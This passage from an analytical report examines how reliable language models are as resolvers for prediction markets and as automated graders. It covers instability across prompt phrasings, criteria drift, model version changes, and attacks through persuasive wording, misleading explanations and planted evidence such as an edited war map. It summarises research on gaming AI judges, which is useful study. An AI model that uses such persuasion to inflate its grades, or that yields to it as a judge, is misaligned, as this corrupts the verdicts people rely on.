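That figure overstates how inconsistent the best model was. Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and one phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4, the most capable model, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 scenarios (91%), but under all nine for only five scenarios. A party who wanted a certain verdict could often have found a phrasing that produced it.

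An average of about 30 people also judged each scenario, so the researchers could check whether the models' probabilities reflected how divided people were. With the best phrasing of the prompt, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who considered a loss covered. They predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracks and leaks, and her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability. The question had asked how people would understand "internal source", so GPT-4 may have given too little weight to the fact that paint is not water.

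*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found unstable answers when it tested language models on 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge on the panel dissented. Each question therefore came with two well-written opinions on opposite sides.

Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Choi's findings but proposes another kind of program, a classifier called Arbitrus that he and his colleagues built. They report that it gave perfectly consistent answers in a smaller version of Choi's test, though they have an interest in the result because Arbitrus is their product. Consistency is also easy to achieve without good judgment. With the plain yes-or-no phrasing, three of the models in Purushothama and colleagues' test gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios, whatever had happened in them.

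Kieffaber argues that consistency is a judge's highest purpose, so long as people can amend the rules. Hall makes a similar argument for prediction markets. He proposes fixing the model, the prompt and the permitted sources when a contract opens, so that traders can inspect them before betting. The model then only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its tendencies. Fixing the prompt removes one source of instability, but the wording of the rules and the evidence still change with every contract. If small changes of wording can reverse a verdict, a model's past decisions are a poor guide to its next one. Whoever writes the contract could also test several phrasings privately and publish the one that suits them.

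*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes both that one correct answer exists and that a capable model can supply it. According to the paper, most critics attack only the second assumption. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a model rules that the ban covers ambulances, however the question is worded. The ruling would pass any test of stability but obscure the fact that a reasonable reader could disagree.

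All of these experiments with published details used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well be more consistent. Verdicts also seem more consistent on ordinary forecasting questions than on contested legal ones. Two of Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents had identical prompts and disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions, or 4.7%. Each disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on about 6.7%. Changing the instructions added only about two percentage points of disagreement, although the questions had passed a filter for clarity and the rules stayed the same.

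### Spotting an unclear question in advance

Gensyn, a company developing AI oracles, argues in *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* that unclear wording should be fixed with more precise rules, not a different resolver. Someone would then have to find the unclear rules before people start forecasting, and two studies of prediction markets differ on how well a model can do this. Wen and colleagues concluded that a contract's text barely helps to predict a dispute, while Free Systems found that it helps a good deal.

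| | Wen and colleagues | *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1,098 from Polymarket, half of them disputed | 10,000 from Polymarket and Kalshi, with extra disputed ones |
| What the model did | Predicted a dispute after seeing 12 examples | Scored the rules from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws |
| Training on past disputes | None | A separate program learned to predict disputes from the scores |
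| What counted as a dispute | Any challenge | Challenges not dismissed as premature |
| Best result | 57% of contracts classified correctly | About three in four pairs ranked correctly |

The two results use different measures. Free Systems reports the AUC, which is roughly how often the program assigns the higher risk to the disputed contract in a pair where only one was disputed. Ranking a pair is easier than classifying a single contract because it requires no risk cutoff. In Wen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted too few disputes. It flagged about 295 contracts, 186 of which were disputed, and missed the other 363 disputed contracts.

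Assuming that the risk scores of disputed and undisputed contracts follow bell curves of equal width puts the results on a common scale. Claude's answers then correspond to ranking about 62% of pairs correctly, and the Free Systems result corresponds to classifying about 68% of contracts correctly. The difference in measures therefore explains only part of the gap.

The definition of a dispute could account for much of the rest. Wen and colleagues counted challenges to premature proposals, which can happen however clear the rules are, while Free Systems left out disputes that UMA had dismissed as premature. Suppose half of Wen and colleagues' disputes were about timing and left no trace in the rules. A program that ranked 75% of pairs correctly for the other disputes, and did no better than chance on these, would score

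0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%

This is almost exactly Claude's estimated figure. It is only an illustration, because nobody has published the share of timing disputes in that sample.

GPT-4o's result also casts doubt on the conclusion that the text contains little information. It classified 40% of the contracts correctly, too far below 50% to be chance with 1,098 contracts. Reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than Claude. The rules evidently differed between the two groups in some way that GPT-4o detected but misinterpreted. It may have flagged vague political contracts and passed clear sports contracts that then drew premature proposals. A program trained on past disputes would have learned to reverse such a mistake, but the models in this test had only a dozen examples to learn from.

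Free Systems had GPT-4.1 score each contract's rules on the ten flaws, then trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to find which scores went with disputes. The strongest warning signs of a dispute were a vaguely defined core question, doubt about which person or organization counts, and no named source for the outcome. The first versions of the grading prompt were too lenient on rules that relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Free Systems then had GPT-4.1 grade the weakest route to a verdict that each contract allowed, which improved its grading of those rules.

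The result may still be too favorable. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* acknowledges that GPT-4.1 might have remembered some disputes from its training data and graded those rules more harshly. Free Systems plans to rule this out by repeating the test on contracts that have not yet resolved. Memory probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wen and colleagues' models could also have remembered disputes and still did badly. Free Systems also reported the best of several statistical methods it tried, which tends to inflate a result slightly. And the scores may partly reflect how hard the events are to judge, not just how well the rules are written, because such events are also hard to write rules for. In that case, rewriting the rules would prevent fewer disputes than the prediction suggests.

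Even a good warning system would produce many false alarms, because people challenge only about 1.3% of UMA's proposals. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a program that ranks three in four pairs correctly could catch half of the disputes, but it would also flag 17% of the undisputed contracts. Among 1,000 contracts with 13 disputes, it would catch six or seven and raise about 168 false alarms.

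However, many of those alarms would be about real flaws. A dispute needs both an unclear rule and an event that falls in the unclear part of it. If Zelensky had worn his usual military clothing throughout June, the contract would have counted as undisputed, even though its rules would have been just as unclear about what counts as a suit. This limits how well any reader of the rules can predict disputes, but the warnings are still useful because an author can add a definition in minutes while the question is a draft.

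Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions that had passed Bosse and colleagues' filters and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The expert who resolved a separate sample of 100 questions annulled three, none because of vague wording. The filters seem to have removed most of the badly worded questions, but they were less successful at checking whether the named source would publish the answer. Checking that source beforehand might have revealed the problem with two of the three annulled questions.

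## How the standard of judgment shifts over time

The standard behind a rule can change even if its wording stays the same. If a grader passes vague answers in March and fails them in June, a model tested in June will look worse than an equally good one tested in March. This is called criteria drift. It can happen because people change their minds about what they want, someone edits the grading prompt, or a company replaces the grading model. If a question stays open for months, something may also happen that its author never considered.

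### Criteria that people settle by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term after watching nine practitioners build automatic graders with a program called EvalGen. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a pass-or-fail check for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a grader. Meanwhile the user marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

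Most participants worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and was told not to extract hashtags. Participants had 100 outputs and up to 40 minutes, and thought aloud as they worked.

Two of them began with the rule that every item on the list had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. A list with two proper nouns and one common noun would have failed early in the session and passed later.

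The instruction about hashtags seemed clear until an output listed "Nike" for a tweet containing "#Nike". One participant wanted the name left out, and another wanted it kept without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked only for the hash character. A third participant was unsure which reading to adopt and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Grading some outputs first helped, but participants who did so still refined their criteria afterwards. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. That made the marks look more reliable but gave EvalGen a standard the participant no longer held.

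The study was small and the sessions were short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. The researchers also did not measure how many marks changed.

A later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), did measure changes in people's scores. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and didn't know that one idea would appear in both. Their overall scores for that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect repeatability. A change in one person's score had to reach 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be distinguishable from noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically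 significant, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable.

This suggests that some apparent drift is random variation. But Zhang and colleagues fixed the eight qualities in advance, so their participants could not add or redefine criteria as EvalGen's users did. The variation still affected the study's results. The researchers tuned a model to the first round's scores and used it to choose ideas for the second, but the apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's scores.

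A grader can check for this kind of drift by marking the first 20 cases again at the end, without seeing the original marks. Scattered changes look more like noise, but if most go in one direction, the standard has probably moved and the other early cases need regrading too.

### Editing the prompt

Free Systems revised its prompt repeatedly while building the grader that scores contract rules for possible flaws. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* explains that an early version named institutions that might settle a question, including the Federal Reserve, FIFA, the Grammys and Spotify's charts. These were meant as examples, but GPT-4.1 stuck to them and failed to recognise similar institutions in other fields. A contract that relied on a national cricket board, for instance, might have received a bad score even though its source was good. Free Systems replaced the names with a general description of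 what the model should look for.

Another such revision was the instruction to grade a contract by the least reliable way it could be resolved, which ended the lenient scores for vague sources. For the Zelensky suit contract, this would mean considering what happens if news outlets disagree.

Both edits probably improved the grader, but they also changed what a score meant. A contract that scored 1 for its sources under the early prompt might score 3 under the final one, even if its rules stayed the same. Free Systems avoided mixing the two standards by grading its large sample with the finished prompt. The grader's later success at predicting disputes is therefore not evidence of how well the earlier versions worked.

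*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers did a manual check.

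An edit can also fit past cases too closely. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that periodically rewrote a grader's rubric to match human scores for shop chatbots' conversations. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4 nano, the grader's typical error fell to 0.37 on a five-point scale, 58% better than with the original prompt. When the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations, the error rose to 0.66, about 12% worse than with the original prompt, before further rewriting brought it down to 0.52. The program received immediate and reliable human scores in these runs, which a working system would rarely have.

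The simplest check is to run the old and new prompts on the same saved cases and read every verdict that changes. The set should include some cases the editor did not look at while revising the prompt. If the resolver searches the web, each saved case has to include the evidence, because otherwise a verdict may change only because the search results did.

### Replacing the model

Developers usually select a hosted model by name, but Sunkavalli (2026) warns in *LLM Judges as Raters* that some names are aliases that the provider can point to a different version. The grader can then change even though the user's settings stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from comparing openly named versions, which shows how much an unannounced switch could matter.

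In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it announced its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. Even when told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

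The gap is too large to be explained by chance. In that smaller sample, rerunning the same version moved one paper across the line for each Opus model, while changing the version moved 15 of 22 papers, all downwards. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, so they broadly agreed on which papers were better but disagreed on how good a paper had to be to cross the line.

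Newer versions are not always stricter. Sunkavalli tested five version changes on 977 Brazilian student essays, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested several on machine-learning research proposals.

| Version change | Material | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Conference papers | Acceptances down 52 percentage points | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Conference papers | Acceptances down 53 percentage points | Guo |
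| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Student essays | Scores down 133 points out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Student essays | Scores up 125 points out of 1,000 | Sunkavalli |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Research proposals | Scores down 0.73 standard deviations | Zhang and Yang |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Research proposals | Scores up 0.33 standard deviations | Zhang and Yang |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Research proposals | 93% of scores identical | Zhang and Yang |

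The Mistral case shows why comparing average scores is not enough. The new version gave nearly all proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a different explanation for each and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before adopting it. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the new version. If the ranking has changed by more than it does between runs of the old version, the developer should rescore everything. Adjusting the scores is enough only when the whole scale has moved up or down.

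A model's standard can also shift because a newer version reads papers more carefully. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's criticisms. Opus 5.5's criticisms alone lowered acceptances by 35 points. After a neutral rewrite, its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 may therefore be the more thorough reviewer, but an acceptance threshold set for Opus 4.6 would still give the wrong results with Opus 5.5's reviews.

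All of these tests involve judgments of quality. A resolver that compares an official figure with a threshold should change much less between model versions. One that decides whether an announcement counts as "permanent" peace could plausibly change as much as these graders did, but none of these studies tested a forecasting resolver across versions.

### Re-judging a fixed set of old cases

When a chatbot's scores fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these causes using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current grader repeatedly rescores this set while it grades new answers. Neither the answers nor the human scores change, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader.

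The usual way to watch this gap is to run a statistical test every time a new score arrives. At a 5% error rate per test, false alarms accumulate, and Li found that they occurred in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li instead treats the monitoring as a series of bets that the grader has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each rescored answer by

eᵢ = 1 + λᵢ(q₀ − gᵢ)

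Here gᵢ is the gap between the grader's score and the human score, rescaled from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λᵢ is a stake chosen before the new score arrives. If the grader has not changed, gᵢ averages q₀ and each factor averages 1, so the bettor has no expected gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often someone checks it. If the grader has become harsher, gᵢ tends to fall below q₀ and the wealth grows. A second bet with the sign reversed tests for leniency, and Li raises the alarm threshold because several bets run at once.

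The method identified a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. In 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt had made the product appear to get worse, it correctly attributed the apparent decline to the grader. Smaller changes take more cases to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

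A fixed set of cases cannot show that the incoming cases have changed. In Kleinkop and colleagues' runs, the grader lost accuracy because the mix of conversations changed, while its verdicts on the old ones may not have changed at all. Developers therefore also need people to grade some recent cases.

### Events the author did not foresee

A forecasting question can become harder to resolve even when its resolver stays the same. The 2025 shutdown contract relied on a government website that turned out to lag a day behind events. The suit contract depended on reporters' choice of words, which changed between May and June.

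Old cases are little help here because the new event resembles none of them. A better check is to periodically apply the criteria to current facts while the question is open, using each permitted source separately. If the sources start to lead to different verdicts, the question's author still has time to clarify the criteria. For the shutdown contract, someone could have asked in advance how quickly the website usually changes.

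### Inconsistency without any lapse of time

A resolver can also treat similar questions differently on the same day. Kota's dataset included 486 markets with two linked questions each. For example, a market might ask whether Stripe will go public in a given year and, separately, whether Klarna will. Three models voted on both questions using the same evidence. They got both right in 380 markets, both wrong in 39, and one right and one wrong in the other 67 (13.8%). When the models saw each other's arguments before voting, the share of mixed results rose to 18.5%.

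A mixed result does not prove that the standard shifted between the two questions. If the articles mention Klarna's listing but omit Stripe's, a resolver can apply the same standard to both companies and still be wrong about one. The models were right on about 85% of these linked questions. If their errors had been independent, about 25% of the markets would have had mixed results:

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

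The lower observed figure means errors tended to come in pairs, probably because both questions relied on the same incomplete evidence. Counting verdicts that cannot both be true, such as two winners of one election, would measure inconsistency more directly. Still, Kota is right that traders could exploit mixed results by betting on one question against the other.

### Fixing the resolver when a contract opens

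In an a16z crypto essay, Andrew Hall proposes fixing the model, prompt and permitted sources when a contract opens, which would rule out deliberate changes to the resolver after betting starts. The contract's creator would record all three on a blockchain, where nobody could quietly alter them. At the deadline, the chosen model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

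Hall accepts that the model will sometimes misread an article or apply the criteria inconsistently. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," he writes. Known faults still leave traders with a fair bet, but they make the price less informative. If q is the probability of the event, s the probability that the resolver answers Yes when it happens, and f the probability that it answers Yes when it does not, the fair price of a Yes contract that pays $1 is

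q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a cautious resolver recognises 80% of such events when they happen and wrongly reports 2% of those that don't. The fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the resolver reports the event is about 57 cents. Traders who know these error rates lose nothing, but anyone who reads the price as a forecast will underestimate the event's probability by 13 percentage points. Hall himself complains that bad resolution makes prices mix the event's probability with guesses about the ruling. A predictable but inaccurate model would have the same effect.

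Delphi, a platform made by Gensyn, already puts the idea into practice. An AI model chosen by the market's creator settles each market. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that cloud models such as Gemini 3 can look things up online, but with a loss of reproducibility. On Delphi's verifiable markets, anyone can rerun the model and confirm its answer, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*. The investor a16z crypto published Hall's essay and also backs Gensyn, as The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports.

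Long contracts can outlast the model named to resolve them. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, according to Guo. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 mid-study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model and all 12 test requests were refused. A contract that named this model would have had no resolver. The creator could name a successor in advance, but the successor might apply a different standard from the one traders had priced in. A downloadable model avoids the problem, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Zhang and Yang specified the exact file versions of their open models, and they caution that even a dated version of a hosted model is not guaranteed to keep the same weights.

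Search results are harder to fix, because a list of permitted sources does not determine what those sources will publish. Kota's models wrongly denied that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* because their search had missed him. With the same prompt and better search results, they could well have answered Yes. Kota saved the evidence so that later runs would start from identical material. An exchange could do the same, which would let anyone check how the model reached its verdict. But this does not help traders predict the verdict beforehand, because the evidence can only be saved once it exists. Hall acknowledges that fixing the sources also shows people where to plant stories.

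Unforeseen events are the hardest test of the claim that a model's rulings are predictable. For the shutdown contract, a fixed model would probably have followed the website and answered November 13, which traders could have worked out from the rule. The Venezuelan election would have been harder to predict, because its rule made official information the primary source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting, with no provision for a conflict between the two. A model's record on ordinary contracts may not show how it will resolve such a case. Mistral Small 3.2 gave almost every research proposal the same score, yet it distinguished between pieces of code in Zhang and Yang's separate test of code reviews.

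Hall's proposal is therefore best suited to short contracts with clear rules and stable sources, although these cause the fewest disputes. He recommends starting with low-stakes markets to build a record, and would let people decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. The contract would have to state in advance who can overrule the model and on what grounds. Otherwise traders would again be betting partly on a decision that someone makes after the event.

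## How persuasive wording and planted evidence sway a verdict

People who want a particular verdict can influence a resolver through what it reads, even if nobody can alter the resolver itself. A student can flatter the grader in the answer it is marking. A trader can argue for Yes on a forum that the resolver reads. Someone can also falsify a source that the rules tell the resolver to trust, such as a map or a news report.

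Persuasive framing, such as flattery, is wording that makes a verdict more attractive without adding relevant evidence, and a good resolver should ignore it. Advocacy is harder to handle because it can mix useful evidence with pressure. A falsified source is even worse, because a resolver can read it and apply the rules correctly but still reach the wrong verdict.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong answers

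Mathematics is a good subject for testing persuasion because persuasive wording doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added persuasive sentences to the solutions and had 14 language models score them from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for four of these judges on the six benchmarks, or 24 combinations for each persuasion technique.

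| Technique | What the added sentence did | Score rose in | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claimed that the grader had approved similar work before | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Authority | Claimed that a mathematics expert had checked the solution | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| Reciprocity | Asked for fair treatment in return for the writer's care | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| Identity | Told the grader that a logical model would agree | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
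| Majority | Claimed that 93% of people agreed | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | Praised the grader's expertise | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Pity | Mentioned effort and difficult circumstances | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

Even the most effective technique raised scores by only 3.55%, enough to move a score of 3.6 to about 3.7. The largest increase among these four judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Scores from some very small models changed much more. Llama 3.2 1B's scores on the same problems rose by 53% when the solution cited an expert.

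Persuasion raised scores more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion-parameter version, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini, so larger models were not reliably more resistant. Combining two techniques increased the effect. For Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized judge, using the consistency and identity techniques together raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark.

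Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but the averages in the table leave out every case in which the score fell. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and the average change across all of them was a drop of about 0.7%. Claiming that a majority agreed lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. The result for the consistency technique is stronger, since its average increase is still 3.2% with its two failures included. Someone who can test sentences in advance would use only those that raise the score.

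Even without any persuasion, GPT-4o gave the deliberately wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. A wrong solution could earn some points fairly, because the prompt also asked about clarity and completeness, but the grader's ordinary leniency still seems to have mattered far more than the added sentences.

Persuasive wording also swayed Qwen 2.5 14B when it compared two wrong solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding an appeal to consistency to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share fell by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the extra wins came from ties.

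These results are weak evidence of how a current model would resolve a forecasting question, because the newest judge dated from April 2025 and none of the questions involved forecasting. A shift of a tenth of a point would change a Yes-or-No verdict only in a close case. The study also included no correct solutions, so we can't tell whether the graders became worse at spotting mistakes or more generous to every solution. Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution with the original, so adding any sentence at all might have caused part of the change.

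### Explanations that merely sound plausible

A newer experiment addresses the last two problems, though with images instead of mathematics. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models images, such as charts or medical scans, each with a question and a proposed answer. The answer came alone, with a plain explanation, or with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The models had no reference answer and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

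On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when shown them alone, 29.7% with a plain explanation, and 29.9% with a persuasive argument, so deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary explanation. Cai and colleagues also had three models rate how rhetorical the arguments were, and the ratings did not correlate with how far each technique misled the judges.

The judges also became more willing to accept right answers. They rejected 23.3% of these without an explanation and 12.6% with a plain one. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate a judge's skill from its willingness to say yes. If W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects, then

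Skill: d′ = z(W) − z(R)

Criterion: c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. With the average figures above, a plain explanation changes d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The lower criterion (c) means that the judges accepted answers more readily, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed.

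Overall accuracy can hide this shift. Suppose a resolver with these error rates checks 100 proposed outcomes, 10 of which are wrong. Without explanations, it would accept about 6 of the wrong ones and reject 21 of the right ones, making 27 mistakes. With explanations, it would accept 7 wrong ones and reject 11 right ones, making 18 mistakes. Its accuracy would improve even though it accepted more wrong outcomes, and a false payout is usually harder to undo than the delay from rejecting a right outcome.

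Two controls suggest that the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Generic text that supported no particular answer made them slightly more likely to reject answers, while an explanation taken from a different question made them reject far more, including correct ones. A filter that removed only flattery and appeals to authority would therefore miss most of the problem, because an ordinary, relevant but mistaken explanation also sways the judges.

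Some newer models rejected more wrong answers on the main test when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, but explanations misled it on a separate set of images. GPT-5.4's rejection rate, by contrast, fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Knowing the answer helped the judges but did not fully protect them. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

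### Rewording a claim in automated fact-checking

Of the tasks researchers have studied, automated fact-checking is the closest to resolving a question. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims about facts in Wikipedia using 15 techniques common in propaganda. The rewrites changed the tone and emphasis of each claim but were meant to preserve whether it was true.

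The main fact-checker is a small text classifier called RoBERTa. Given the correct evidence, it correctly classified 94% of the original short claims, 91% of their neutral paraphrases and 76% of their persuasive versions. When it had evidence, one of its two kinds of mistake became more common and the other less common.

| Claims that RoBERTa had judged correctly before the rewriting | Without evidence | With correct evidence |
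|---|---|---|
| False claims it now accepted | 31% | 7% |
| True claims it now rejected | 22% | 39% |

When the program had evidence, persuasive wording was much less likely to make it accept a false claim. But persuasive wording made true claims match the evidence less closely, and the program then tended to reject them. This could be a problem for forecasting resolvers, which already lean towards No when the evidence does not quite fit.

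Vague wording did the most damage. Replacing "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season", for instance, makes a claim harder to contradict and gives the search engine less specific terms to match. Such rewriting cut the share of correct pages in the top five results of a standard keyword search by 54 percentage points. When the program had the right evidence, attacking someone's reputation or changing the subject almost never made it accept a false claim.

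Some of the lost accuracy may come from flawed rewrites rather than mistakes by the program. Leite and colleagues kept a technique if more than 80% of the rewrites they checked still had their original label. Very few of the rest had the opposite label, so some claims had probably become too vague to judge. The three main fact-checkers were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters.

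The attacker in this experiment changed the claim but not the evidence. Traders on an exchange usually cannot rewrite a question, though its author can word it vaguely from the start. The results are therefore more relevant to badly written criteria than to planted evidence.

### Two sides before a judge

Traders in a dispute argue openly for the verdict they want, and a model with web search may find their posts. Whether the posts help or harm the verdict depends partly on whether the model finds arguments from one side or both. AI safety researchers have studied a similar setup called "debate" since 2018, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. They hope that people could use debate to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

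Debate clearly helps when the advocates know something the judge doesn't. In 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and the judge did better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits in 2024 on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

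A resolver that searches poorly is much like a judge who cannot see the passage. Kota's models missed the announcement that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, and an advocate for Yes would have had an incentive to give them the link. In the dispute over Zelensky's suit, everyone had already seen the photographs, so advocates could offer little more than interpretations of the rule.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether argument also helps a judge that has access to all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a version that left out the critic.

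The critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. Their rate of endorsing wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often with or without the critic. Hearing only the proposer made judges more inclined to agree with it, whether the solution was right or wrong, much as explanations did in Cai and colleagues' study.

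In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising correct solutions and made no difference. The judges also checked the work less after receiving a critique, and took the critic's disagreement as evidence without verifying it. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. An objection such as "the program fails on this input" helps a judge that works through the input, but may mislead one that accepts the objection unchecked.

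A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A resolver could therefore get most of that benefit by asking a strong model for the best objection to a proposed verdict, then checking that objection against the sources.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, one of them false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges answered before and after reading the debate.

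| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The title's contrast between people and models is somewhat misleading, because the people began below 50% and had far more room to improve. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they were less accurate than the larger models had been before it. Gemma's result is still cause for concern, because a weak judge became less accurate after hearing the truth and a falsehood defended equally well.

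A single advocate was no safer. When Claude Opus 4.5 argued for only one answer, which was sometimes false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Human judges' accuracy did not improve either. A resolver that reads a proposer's case without looking for evidence against the proposal is in the same position as these judges.

### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket offered a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by mid-month. The verdict depended on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Shortly before the contract resolved, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The contract paid out on Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

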